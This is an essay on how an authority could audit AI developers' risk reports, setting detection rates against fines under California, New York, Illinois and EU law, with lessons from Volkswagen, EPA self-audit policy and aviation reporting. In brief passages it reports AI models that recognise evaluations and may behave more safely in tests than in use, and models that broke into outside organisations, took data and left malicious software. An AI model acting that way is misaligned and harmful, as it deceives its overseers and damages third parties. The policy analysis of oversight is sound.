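Polluters behave better when they know someone is measuring. For years, American monitoring sites measured particulates only one day in six, on a schedule published in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite images to compare those days with the days in between and found about 1.6% less particulate pollution on monitored days. The gap was larger when a city was at risk of breaking the federal limit, and cities issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local officials were helping to lower the readings. The average effect is small, but a single company can prepare for an inspection much more thoroughly than a whole city can prepare for a monitored day.

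From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The cars passed official tests for years. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference in 2014 by driving them on ordinary roads with portable instruments, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in 2015.

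An AI developer could similarly give auditors a version of its model with stricter safeguards than the one its customers use. In the moderate-assurance audits that Brundage and colleagues describe, auditors confirm that the model they tested is the one in use. Auditors could also follow the West Virginia researchers' example by opening ordinary customer accounts without telling the developer and comparing the answers with those from the official test.

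Tests of an AI model can mislead an auditor even if nobody at the company intended it, a difficulty that Volkswagen's regulators did not face. Researchers have found that some models can recognise when they are being evaluated, and Apollo Research lists this among the limits of testing a finished model. If a model behaves more safely in tests than in use, the results will mislead the developer too, so the developer's risk estimate could be honest and still too low.

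Surprise matters less for documents, which a developer can't easily rewrite after the event. An auditor who asks for last year's emails will see what people wrote before they knew what she would ask for. But a developer that expects an audit every January can make sure nobody writes down an awkward forecast. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers consider a trial audit before the legal duty begins. This would help an honest developer correct its mistakes, but also show a dishonest one what auditors ask for. The authority could reduce that advantage by varying the questions and choosing at random which claims to examine. The Illinois audit provisions don't call for unannounced visits, but embedded evaluators would partly make up for that, since a company can't prepare specially for someone who is there every day.

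### Employees who know the answer

A developer that keeps its real forecast out of its files still has to share that forecast with the people who use it, and any of them could tell the authority. In a study of alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) found that employees exposed 17% of the cases and auditors only 10%. Employees exposed a much larger share in health care, where the law can reward people who reveal fraud against the government.

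Whistleblowers can also expose a false report that the authority did not audit. In the running example, an authority whose audits recognise half of false reports has to audit 36.7% of the lowest reports. If there were also a one in ten chance, independent of the audit, that an employee would reveal the lie, the authority would have to audit only 18.6% of them.

Illinois protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state that the developer has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. The Act offers no reward for reporting. Brundage and colleagues include bounties in their very high level of assurance, though only for revealing theft or hidden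 computing.

Interviews are one of the main ways for an auditor to learn what a company privately believes, but employees will speak up only if they believe they are safe. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them said they believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whichever account is right, staff who fear for their jobs will tell auditors less.

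Some false reports would be known to only a few people. If three executives agreed to file 0.1% and discussed the true figure only among themselves, the engineers might never know that the report was false. An authority could make such a lie harder to hide by requiring the developer to show the filed estimate to its safety staff, who could then see whether it differed from the figure they had given.

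### Breaches that the companies had missed

Auditors and whistleblowers can expose a lie only if someone at the company knows the truth, and in 2026 some companies did not know what their own models had done. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside organisations months earlier without anyone noticing at the time. Freedman and Hadfield write that a contractor had put the test system online by mistake. The models took data from one organisation and left malicious software at another.

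Suppose that a developer in this position had filed a risk report before the review, stating that none of its models had ever attacked an outsider. The statement would have been an honest mistake. An auditor would have found that it matched the company's list of incidents, and interviews would not have exposed the error because the staff believed the statement too.

The evidence was already in the company's records, so an auditor who searched the raw logs might have found the breaches before the company did. Searching the logs is a different and much larger task than checking whether a report matches the company's files. According to Tom's Guide, METR investigates an incident by reading transcripts of what the models did, interviewing employees and studying the training that might have encouraged the behaviour. An auditor could apply the same method to a random sample of logs in which nobody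 had reported a problem.

Such a search would give the authority one catch rate for lies and another for mistakes. A developer that honestly missed a breach would have to correct its report, and its premium might rise. The number of missed breaches in the sample would also help the authority judge how many others remained and how far to trust the developer's claim to know its own risks.

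## Are the available penalties large enough?

An authority that is unlikely to catch misreporting can compensate by raising the penalty for it, which was $4 billion in the running example. Several governments already punish false statements about the risks of AI, but the American fines are capped at a few million dollars.

### What the laws charge for a false statement

California's SB 53 sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and the fine applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law also bars smaller companies that train equally powerful models from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but it sets no fine for them if they do. An earlier version of the bill had a maximum of $10 million, according to the California State Assembly analysis. SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have capped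 fines at a percentage of the cost of the computing a developer used, 10% for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Its penalty clause, the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026), allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These limits were originally $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A column in the New York Law Journal calls the stakes "modest" and reports that the governor pressed for lower penalties.

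The Illinois General Assembly chose the same two limits as New York. Its Act takes effect in January 2027, according to Latham & Watkins, and the compulsory audits begin a year later. A developer that fails to hire an auditor faces the same maximum fine as one that lies. If Illinois also charged premiums like those in the running example, a developer that had lied could refuse the audit, pay $1 million and keep its $900 million. The penalty for refusing an audit therefore has to be at least as large as the penalty for failing one.

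The European Union allows much larger fines. *Article 101* of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% is the higher figure once turnover passes €500 million. The Commission can impose this fine on a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, or that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information when the Commission requests it. A provider faces the same maximum if it refuses to let the Commission evaluate a model, so refusing doesn't reduce the fine it could receive.

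### Enforcement so far

As of early December 2026, California does not appear to have sued anyone for a fine under SB 53. In February an AI watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in breach of its own safety commitments. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that the company was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026).

In November the state did sue OpenAI, over the attack on Hugging Face. On its title page, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The state's lawyers allege that OpenAI misled the public about how securely it tested its models, and that it answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the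 suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that the company's efforts to deal with it had been extensive and transparent.

California's Attorney General wants the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he objects to, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If he wins, OpenAI could lose far more than SB 53's maximum fine. SB 53 and the Illinois Act both leave other laws in force, so a developer that lies about its risks could lose more than the fines in those two acts. How much more would depend on the courts, so the total is a poor basis for setting audit rates.

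### The fines in the running example

In the running example, a developer saves $900 million in premiums by reporting a risk of 1% as 0.1%. Suppose that, if caught, it pays a fine of F million dollars on top of the premium it avoided. To deter the lie, the chance of catching it (the audit probability multiplied by the catch rate) must be at least 900 / (900 + F).

| Maximum fine | Where it applies | Chance of catching the lie needed for deterrence |
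|---|---|---|
| $1 million | California; first violation in New York or Illinois | 99.9% |
| $3 million | Later violations in New York or Illinois | 99.7% |
| $10 million | Earlier version of California's bill; New York's original limit for a first violation | 98.9% |
| $30 million | New York's original limit for later violations | 96.8% |
| $1.5 billion | EU, for a developer with a turnover of $50 billion | 37.5% |
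| $4 billion | The running example | 18.4% |

None of these laws charges a premium, so the table shows only how the fines compare with the sums a premium might involve. The American fines would add almost nothing to the cost of repaying a premium. A company with Anthropic's reported revenue of $65 billion a year takes in $1 million every eight minutes. Even the higher limits that California and New York dropped would have made little difference.

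Prosecutors might count one false figure as several violations if the developer repeated it in several documents. But it would take 4,000 fines of $1 million to match the penalty in the running example.

The EU's maximum penalty could deter lying if the audits were good enough. If an audit had an 82% chance of catching a lie, as audits may have had under Gujarat's new rules, the authority would have to audit about 46% of the lowest reports, which is easy with so few developers. If the chance were 12%, as under Gujarat's old rules, the penalty would not deter lying even if the authority audited every report every year.

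The EU fine will often be smaller than the maximum in the table. The Commission has to consider how serious the violation was and how long it lasted, so it may set the fine well below the maximum. A fine of 1% of turnover would raise the required chance of catching a lie from 37.5% to 64.3%. The maximum is also based on the previous year's turnover, so it lags behind the current turnover of a fast-growing developer. If the developer's turnover had doubled to $50 billion in a year, the maximum would be $750 million, and the authority would have to catch 54.5% of lies.

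If developers pay no premium, one caught lying has no missing premium to repay, so the fine alone has to deter lying. Suppose a false statement spared a developer a delay that would have cost it $600 million. A fine of $1.5 billion would deter the lie if the authority caught at least 40% of such statements, but a fine of $3 million would not, even if the authority caught them all.

### Fines that grow with the lie

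A fixed maximum fine deters less as the developer saves more by lying. The authority can avoid this by setting the fine as a multiple of the missing premium. If the fine is k times the missing premium, the authority has to catch a lie with probability 1 / (1 + k) to deter it, whatever the size of the lie. A fine equal to the missing premium requires a 50% chance of detection, and a fine three times as large requires 25%. The $4 billion penalty in the running example is about 4.4 times the missing premium.

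SB 1047 would have linked fines to computing costs, so they would have grown with the size of the developer's training run but not with the size of its lie. If the computing had cost $1 billion, the maximum fine for a first violation would have been $100 million. With that maximum, the authority in the running example would have had to catch 90% of lies to deter them.

A premium makes the developer's gain easy to calculate, because the authority only has to subtract what the developer paid from what it owed. Other gains are harder to measure. If a false report let a developer release a model three months early, someone would have to estimate what the developer would have earned by waiting. A court that ordered OpenAI to give up its profits from risky testing would face a similar problem. Taking away the gain is also not enough to deter lying, because a liar would break even if caught and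 profit if not.

The authority can also audit old reports. If each yearly audit covers the current report and the previous four, every report is audited five times. With a fine of $1.5 billion, each false report must have a 37.5% chance of exposure, which five independent audits provide if each has a 9% chance of exposing the lie. With a fine of $3 million, each audit would need a 68% chance.

Five audits of the same report are unlikely to be independent, though. If the company never wrote down its real forecast, all five may miss the lie for the same reason. Auditing old reports again helps most when new evidence has turned up, for example when an employee leaves and decides to talk.

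### Withdrawing the indemnity

The government could stop covering a developer that lied, but this may be a weak penalty because a developer can't lose more than it owns. In the running example, the cover is worth up to $100 billion and the honest premium is $1 billion a year. If the developer owns $20 billion, a 1% annual risk of disaster would cost it at most $200 million a year on average without cover, so it would be better off uncovered. The threat works only if the law forbids developers to operate without cover, or if customers and investors insist on it. Withdrawing cover would also leave the victims of a disaster with nothing beyond the developer's $20 billion.

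The government would do better to pay the victims anyway and then recover the money from a developer whose report proved false. Suppose a developer owns $50 billion, and investigators would have an 80% chance of exposing the lie after a disaster. With a 1% risk of disaster, lying then costs the developer another $400 million a year on average. That leaves only $500 million of its saving for audits to outweigh, so the required chance of catching the lie falls from 18.4% to 10.2%. It would fall less if the disaster destroyed most of the company's value, because the government could recover less.

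### Executives who sign

The law can also punish the executive who signs a false report. An executive usually gets a small part of what the company gains from a lie. Suppose a lie saves the company $900 million and the authority has a 5% chance of catching it. A fine would have to reach $17.1 billion to deter the company. An executive who owns 1% of the company gains about $9 million, and might well refuse to run a 5% risk of prison for that. The threat of prison also works on executives of a company too poor to pay a large fine.

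Under the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a chief executive who wilfully certifies a false financial report faces up to 20 years in prison. An early draft of California's SB 1047 would have widened the crime of perjury, according to the legislature's summary. The AI laws that California, New York and Illinois eventually passed provide only civil penalties for false statements about catastrophic risk.

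In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the state never has to carry out a threat of prison that works, if examinations make no mistakes. But auditors will sometimes make mistakes when they judge a probability. Prosecutors would also have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the executive did not believe the 0.1% estimate she signed, so convictions would probably be limited to crude lies, such as reporting a 0.1% risk a week after telling the board it was 1%.

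In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty and pay $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties, according to the US Department of Justice, and courts later sent two of its employees to prison. The total is close to the misreporting penalty in the running example, so penalties of this size for deceiving a regulator are plausible when the evidence is clear. In this case, prosecutors had hundreds of thousands of cars with the software still in them.

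Personal penalties that need less proof may be more useful. The authority could recover a signatory's bonus or bar her from running an AI developer for some years. A company can reimburse an executive's fine unless the law forbids it, but it can't take on the ban for her. However, a signatory punished only for figures that are too low may choose one that is too high, and a safe developer would then pay more than it should.

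### Closer inspection after a lie

American factories mostly obeyed pollution rules in the 1970s and 1980s, although inspections were infrequent and fines were rare and small. *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (Harrington, 1988) offers an explanation, using a model in which the regulator sorts firms into two groups. The regulator seldom inspects the first group and goes easy on violations there, but it moves any firm it catches into the second group, which it inspects often and fines as heavily as the law allows. A firm in the second group can return to the first by passing inspections. Because the firm wants to return as well as to avoid the fine, a small fine can achieve as much as a larger one would alone.

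The effect can be large. Suppose the authority has a 10% chance each year of catching a lie by a developer in the lenient group. It audits the strict group every year and releases any developer that passes. The fine is $3 million on top of the missing premium, and the developer values next year's money at 90% of this year's. A developer in the strict group will then report honestly if auditors catch at least 57% of lies, rather than 99.7% without the lenient group.

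But the developer is honest only in the strict group. In the lenient group it lies for ten years on average before the authority catches it, then tells the truth for one year to get out of the strict group, so only one report in eleven is honest. Harrington's scheme suits a regulator with thousands of factories, few inspectors and a willingness to accept partial obedience. An authority with five developers can inspect all of them closely from the start.

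The more useful idea for AI is to spread the punishment over later years. The authority could charge a developer it had caught double its normal premium for the next five years. A developer with a true risk of 1% would pay an extra $1 billion a year, or $5 billion in all, and its payments would never exceed the $5 billion yearly limit. The authority would need a 15.3% chance of catching the lie, lower than with the one-off penalty. Doubling the premium would double the developer's incentive to make its models safer, but also its incentive to lie again, so the authority would have to inspect it more closely during those years.

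### Penalties the authority can't or won't collect

Fines based on turnover are weakest against developers with little revenue. A start-up with a turnover of $1 billion might train a model as dangerous as a much larger company's, but the EU could fine it at most $30 million. The American states' fines do not apply to developers with revenue below $500 million. A start-up may also have spent its money by the time an audit finishes. The authority could require a deposit before training begins, although a large deposit would keep some honest start-ups out of the market.

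Courts may reject penalties that seem out of proportion to the offense. EU law requires the Commission's fines to be proportionate, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase them. The US Constitution prohibits excessive fines. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not confiscate the full $357,144 that a man had failed to declare when leaving the country, partly because he had broken only a reporting rule and the money was lawful.

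A developer that hid a 1% risk of catastrophe would have done something much worse. But its lawyers could point out that the economic case for a large penalty depends on how many liars are never caught. A judge who thinks the penalty should match what this developer did may not agree to increase it to make up for the others.

The authority may also be reluctant to ruin a leading company. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), California attracted $366 billion of venture capital linked to the AI industry in 2026, and half of it involved Anthropic or OpenAI. Budget projections show this money helping to turn the state's deficit into a surplus. The state sued OpenAI anyway, so dependence on a company does not rule out enforcement, but a lawsuit is a much smaller step than a penalty that might close the company. Prosecutors also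 have the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after its 2002 conviction for obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, when little of the firm remained.

Developers will discount a penalty they don't expect the authority to use. Suppose they think it would impose the $4 billion penalty on only one in four of the liars it caught, and would collect just the missing premium from the rest. The penalty then deters no more than a $1 billion penalty imposed on every liar caught, and the required chance of catching a lie rises from 18.4% to 47.4%. Legislators could make the threat more credible by writing the formula for the penalty into the law, so that officials had less freedom to waive it.

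They could also choose a form of penalty that does less damage. The law professor John Coffee proposed in 1981 that companies should pay large fines in newly issued shares. A developer worth $500 billion could pay $4 billion by giving up about 0.8% of its equity, without using cash needed for wages or safety work. The cost would fall on its shareholders, who often include the executives who signed the report. The authority would have to sell the shares promptly, because a government that kept them would profit whenever the developer grew.

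## Would penalties make developers investigate their own risks less?

Penalties for misreporting apply to a developer that reports a lower risk than it believes it has, but not to one that believes its risk is low because it never ran the test that would have shown otherwise. If a bad result would cost a company money, it can avoid that cost by not running the test.

When the Coors Brewing Company reviewed its brewery in Golden, Colorado, it found that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol. The state then sought more than $1 million in fines for emissions it would never have known about without the company's review, according to Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*.

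Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, showed that monitoring employees has two opposing effects on a company's expected fines. It deters some offences, which lowers the fines, but it also makes the government more likely to learn about the offences that still happen, which raises them. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, give an example in which the second effect is larger. Without monitoring, five employees break the law and the government catches one in five, so the company expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, only three break the law, but the government catches half of them, so the company expects to pay one and a half fines. The gap grows with the size of the fine. Monitoring adds $5 million to the company's expected fines if each fine is $10 million, and $50 million if each is $100 million.

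Pfaff and Sanchirico studied companies that can't fix a problem until they have investigated it. Suppose a leak does $1 million of damage, and the regulator would catch it half the time if the company had investigated but only a quarter of the time if it hadn't. A fine of $2 million gives a company that has found the leak a reason to spend up to $1 million on repairs. But a company that never investigates expects to pay only $500,000, so it has too little reason to look for the leak. If repairs would cost more than $1 million, the company wouldn't make them, and investigating would just double its expected fine.

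### A test that costs $2 million

Suppose the developer in the running example could spend $2 million to test whether terrorists can get past its safeguards. The result has an 80% chance of supporting a risk of 0.1% and a 20% chance of showing a risk of 1%. Without the test, the developer knows of nothing that contradicts 0.1%, so it files that figure and pays a $100 million premium. With the test, it pays $282 million on average, including the cost of the test, because a bad result raises the premium by $900 million.

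The developer could run the test and hide a bad result, but if the authority has set its audits correctly, lying would also cost it at least $900 million on average. Weaker enforcement would discourage testing less. If the authority had only a 5% chance of catching the lie, the developer would lie, and a bad result would cost it $245 million on average. Stronger penalties therefore make testing less attractive until lying costs as much as honesty. Raising them further makes no difference to that choice, unless the developer fears that auditors will wrongly reject an honest report.

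The problem arises because the untested developer can file 0.1%. If it instead filed the average of the two possibilities, 0.28%, it would owe $280 million, the same as it would pay on average after a test. Testing would then cost it only the $2 million. But an auditor would struggle to prove that a developer with no test results should have filed 0.28%.

Developers have other reasons to test, since they want to avoid a disaster and their engineers need to know what to fix. If the developer could remove the weakness for $50 million, a bad result would cost it $50 million instead of $900 million, and testing would add only $12 million to its average costs. The developer has much more reason to avoid looking for weaknesses that nobody knows how to fix.

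### Charging developers that have not looked

The authority can reverse the choice by charging a higher default premium to developers that haven't run the test, or by requiring the test and fining those that don't run it. The table assumes that the authority always notices a missing test, which is reasonable because a test leaves far more evidence than a belief.

| What a developer pays if it doesn't test | Total | Average cost if it tests | Cheaper choice |
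|---|---|---|---|
| Premium for a 0.1% risk | $100 million | $282 million | Not testing |
| The same premium and a $1 million fine | $101 million | $282 million | Not testing |
| The same premium and a $200 million fine | $300 million | $282 million | Testing |
| Default premium for a 1% risk | $1 billion | $282 million | Testing |

The $1 million fine is the maximum in Illinois for a first violation, and it is less than the test costs. With the default premium, the authority doesn't need to know how likely a bad result is. A $1 billion premium makes the test worth running for any developer that sees more than a 1 in 450 chance of a good result.

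Pfaff and Sanchirico's basic solution likewise sets higher fines for firms that did not investigate. Arlen and Kraakman prefer high penalties that the authority reduces, but does not remove, for firms that monitor themselves and report what they find. A firm that escaped all liability by being careful would have too little reason to limit a dangerous activity. The premium already addresses this concern, because a developer that has tested still pays for the risk that remains.

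How well a duty to test works depends on how it defines an adequate test. Arlen and Kraakman think that even a poorly specified duty is better than none, because it produces some monitoring. But a default premium would also give AI developers a reason to choose tests they expected to pass. If a test misses a dangerous weakness half the time, a developer that ran it five times would have a 97% chance of at least one passing result, assuming the runs were independent, and could file only that one. To prevent this, the authority would have to choose the tests itself or require developers to register each one before running it. Auditors could then search the company's computing logs for unregistered tests.

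When a regulator can't tell whether a firm has investigated, Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest using the way it caught the firm as a clue. In their example, the regulator catches 30% of the harms at firms that investigated and 15% at firms that didn't. It finds a revealing document in 70% of the cases it catches at firms that investigated, and in 20% of those at firms that didn't. It fines a firm one and a third times the harm when it has found such a document, and eight times the harm when it hasn't. (The article prints "one-third", but the sums work only with one and a third.) Either way, a firm's expected fine equals the harm it does, so investigating no longer raises the fine it expects.

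Under this rule, an internal test report would count in an AI developer's favour because it shows that the developer investigated the risk. If the developer filed a lower figure than the report gives, the same report would be the best evidence of a lie. The authority would therefore have to calculate the charge for the risk separately from the penalty for misreporting.

Pfaff and Sanchirico also propose an extra fine for any harm that the firm would have fixed if it had known. For example, an auditor who searched a developer's raw logs might find that one of the developer's agents had broken into another company, as Anthropic found when it reviewed its own records. If an ordinary search would have revealed the break-in and the developer could easily have prevented a repeat, the extra fine would punish it for not searching.

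### Forgiving companies that come forward

Several American states responded to cases like Coors' by keeping companies' environmental audit documents out of court. An AI authority couldn't copy this approach, because internal documents are an auditor's main evidence of what a developer believes. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opposed keeping audits secret and chose in 1995 to reduce penalties instead.

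Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, describe the EPA's policy as revised in 2000. A company has to disclose a violation within 21 days of discovering it, correct it within 60 days, take steps to prevent another and cooperate with the agency. The EPA then waives all of the part of the fine that reflects the gravity of the offence if the company found the violation through a systematic programme of self-audits, and 75% of that part if it didn't. The company still pays the part meant to recover what it gained by breaking the rule. The policy excludes repeated violations and any that caused or might cause serious harm.

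In the running example, the developer's gain is the $900 million in unpaid premium, and the gravity part is the $4 billion misreporting penalty. Under a similar policy, a developer that corrected a false report in time would owe only the $900 million. That would encourage developers that had lied to confess. It wouldn't persuade an honest developer to test, because a bad result would still raise its premium by $900 million. The authority could avoid adding to that cost by not charging for past years in which the developer honestly didn't know about the risk. If it charged for three earlier years as well as the current one, a bad result would cost the developer $3.6 billion.

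*Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2007) reports that nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations under the EPA's policy between 1997 and 2003. Most of what companies disclosed seems to have been minor. Using records from 1994 to 1999, Pfaff and Sanchirico found that failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of disclosed violations but only 17.0% of those the EPA found itself. Of 600 disclosed violations that the EPA highlighted in one newsletter, 511 were failures by the telephone company GTE to notify the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid.

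The exclusion of serious harm probably explains some of this difference. Companies may also have disclosed small violations to look cooperative while keeping quiet about large ones, as Pfaff and Sanchirico had warned in their earlier article. An AI developer could likewise report many trivial flaws while hiding serious ones.

Companies seem more willing to report their own violations when they fear being caught. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently inspected them, prosecuted them or singled them out for scrutiny. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* found no evidence that inspections had this effect. It compared 551 companies that used the policy with 551 that hadn't used it and that regulators had caught breaking the law. Inspectors had probably visited many of the second group, so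 the comparison could hide an effect of inspections.

Some evidence suggests that companies improved after disclosing violations. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that firms that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later complied better and had better environmental performance. Regulators also shifted their attention away from these firms. An earlier draft found strong evidence of improvement at facilities with clean records but none at those with a history of problems. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) found that firms with poor records were less likely to keep their promises to regulate themselves, and concluded that self-regulation can't replace deterrence.

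The companies chose whether to take part, so some might have improved anyway. Even taken at face value, the results suggest that forgiveness works best with companies that already mostly obey the rules. An AI authority that offered forgiveness would still need to audit the developers that never came forward.

### Confidential reports in aviation

American aviation officials went further and kept the reports away from the regulator. Since the 1970s, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report hazards and their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, pays for the system, but the space agency NASA runs it and removes names from the reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) calls it the gold standard for voluntary reporting to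 a body that isn't the regulator. It attributes much of the trust in the system to NASA's lack of authority over airlines.

The FAA doesn't punish people based on the incident reports that pilots send to NASA. It can still record a violation that it learns about in another way, such as from radar. But if the pilot reported the incident to NASA within ten days, the FAA waives the fine or licence suspension. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or conduct that shows a pilot isn't competent to fly. It also excludes anyone the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years.

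Nobody seems to have measured how much safer the system has made flying. Toffel and Short quote Congress's auditors, who found in 2004 that the FAA and NASA had no formal national programme to evaluate it.

A similar system for AI would have trouble hiding who had reported. An unnamed report from one of many thousands of pilots is hard to trace, but with only five large developers, a detailed account of a near-accident would often identify the company to anyone in the industry. The exclusions would carry over more easily, so a developer that deliberately filed a false estimate would get no immunity, while one that honestly missed a problem might.

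Wei and Heim examined reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries and found that few both teach lessons and hold people responsible. Companies won't volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that governments may need several systems, each with one purpose. For AI, one body could collect reports of near misses in confidence while another audited risk reports and set premiums.

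The second body would then lack some of the evidence it needed to set a premium. The aviation rules offer a compromise, because they protect the report but not facts learned from other sources. If auditors found the same incident in a developer's logs, they could count it towards the premium, just as the FAA can act on what it learns from radar.

### Safe harbours for AI developers

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues proposed that AI developers give governments their test results and accounts of dangerous capabilities, harms and near-accidents. Developers that contributed would also receive safety information from one another. Some of the co-authors worked at Google DeepMind, which would be one of the reporting companies.

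The summary of *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* by IAPS, a think tank where one co-author worked, lists ways to overcome companies' reluctance to report. If reporting were compulsory, the law could include a safe harbour from legal liability arising from participation. Regulators could also approve independent auditors and punish deliberate or negligent misreporting. Punishing negligence would help with developers that never investigate their risks, because a company can be negligent about something it doesn't know. If reporting were voluntary, developers could pay a deposit and get it back gradually as they took part in good faith. The deposit resembles a default premium, since a developer that contributes nothing loses money.

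A safe harbour could stop people from using the report in a lawsuit, but it wouldn't stop the premium from rising after a bad result. Suppose a bad result would also add $500 million to the developer's expected losses from lawsuits. If the default premium were $1 billion, a developer with a 20% chance of a bad result would still choose to test. One with a 70% chance would not, because testing would cost it about $1.08 billion on average. With a safe harbour, testing would cost it $732 million on average, so it would test. The safe harbour therefore matters most for the developers most likely to get a bad result. It should protect what they report but leave them liable for a disaster, since removing that liability would weaken their reason to prevent one.

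California's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk, part of SB 53, may also lead companies to say less, because a developer that never mentions the risk can't make a false statement about it. Large developers can't stay silent altogether, because the law makes them publish summaries of their risk assessments. But it doesn't require a chief executive to discuss the risk in an interview or an engineer to write about it online, and a cautious lawyer might advise against both. The small fine is unlikely to frighten a large company, although a public accusation of lying might.

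SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith could also protect developers that don't investigate. A developer that never tested its safeguards can sincerely say that it knows of no serious weakness. Courts would decide whether that statement is reasonable. If they held that a developer can't reasonably claim its model is safe without testing it, the exception would push developers to investigate.

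### Paying developers to find out

Truth serums could instead encourage developers to investigate, since they are meant to pay better-informed respondents more. For one developer in the running example, the extra payment for an informed answer would have to exceed $182 million a year to outweigh the average cost of testing. Five such developers would need more than $910 million, about two-thirds of the $1.4 billion the government would expect them to pay in premiums after testing.

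Arlen and Kraakman warn against paying firms instead of fining them. The government has to pay every firm, including those that would have behaved well anyway, and raising the money through taxes has its own costs. Payments may also keep firms in business that should close. If a firm earns a reward for reporting its employees' offences, it may encourage those offences. A truth serum avoids this last danger as long as it pays no more for bad news than for good news.

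Much smaller payments would be enough under Trout's survey, because averaging 100 answers would cut the cost of a bad result to $9 million. Testing would then cost a developer $3.8 million on average, including $2 million for the test itself. If the agency calculated each developer's premium without using that developer's own answer, a bad result would cost the developer nothing directly, and the payment would have to cover only the test.

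Even so, a developer that skips the test earns something for an honest but uninformed answer, so its incentive to run the test is only the extra payment for an informed one. A rule that scores answers against other people's may pay nothing extra for a finding that nobody else has.

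## How does a truth serum work, and does it need less checking than audits?

A truth serum needs no records or auditors, so an agency could run one without visiting developers. This saves money only if respondents answer honestly when nobody checks. Honesty is one stable outcome of these payment rules, but in other stable outcomes everyone is paid for answers that reveal nothing.

### Answers that prove surprisingly common

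In Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum, each respondent chooses one of several answers and predicts what share of respondents will choose each one. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, give the score for an answer as

ln(share of respondents who gave the answer / average share that respondents predicted).

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the average is a geometric mean, which for predictions of 10% and 40% is 20%.

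Suppose an agency asks 100 experts whether the yearly risk from a certain kind of model is above 1%. If 40 say it is, and the experts predicted on average that 25% would, the answer "above 1%" scores ln(0.40/0.25), or about 0.47. If every expert predicted exactly 25%, the answer "1% or less" scores ln(0.60/0.75), or about −0.22.

Prelec's full rule also scores the predictions. For each possible answer, it multiplies the actual share by ln(predicted share / actual share), and adds up the results. A perfect prediction scores zero and any other scores less. In the example, everyone loses 0.05 for predicting 25% instead of 40%, so the 40 worried experts end up with about 0.42 each and the other 60 with about −0.28 each. When the two parts have equal weight, as here, the gains and losses cancel out. The agency can then set any dollar value per point at no net cost, unless it pays everyone a flat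 fee so that nobody loses money.

An honest answer should prove surprisingly common because people treat their own opinions as evidence about everyone else's. In an experiment published in 1977, Ross, Greene and House asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a sign that said "Repent". The students who were willing gave higher estimates of how many others would agree than those who weren't. Psychologists first regarded this as a bias, but Robyn Dawes later argued that it is reasonable, since your own opinion is a sample of one.

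Suppose everyone knows that either 60% or 20% of experts are worried, meaning they privately put the risk above 1%, and that the two cases were equally likely to begin with. A worried expert thinks there is a 75% chance that the true share is 60%, so she expects half of the others to be worried too. An unworried expert expects only a third of them to be worried. The average prediction of the worried share will lie between a third and a half, so the worried expert expects her honest answer to be more common than people predicted. The unworried expert expects the same of his answer.

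| Answer | Score if 60% are worried | Score if 20% are worried | Average score a worried expert expects | Average score an unworried expert expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1% | 0.34 | −0.59 | 0.11 | −0.28 |
| 1% or less | −0.34 | 0.24 | −0.19 | 0.05 |

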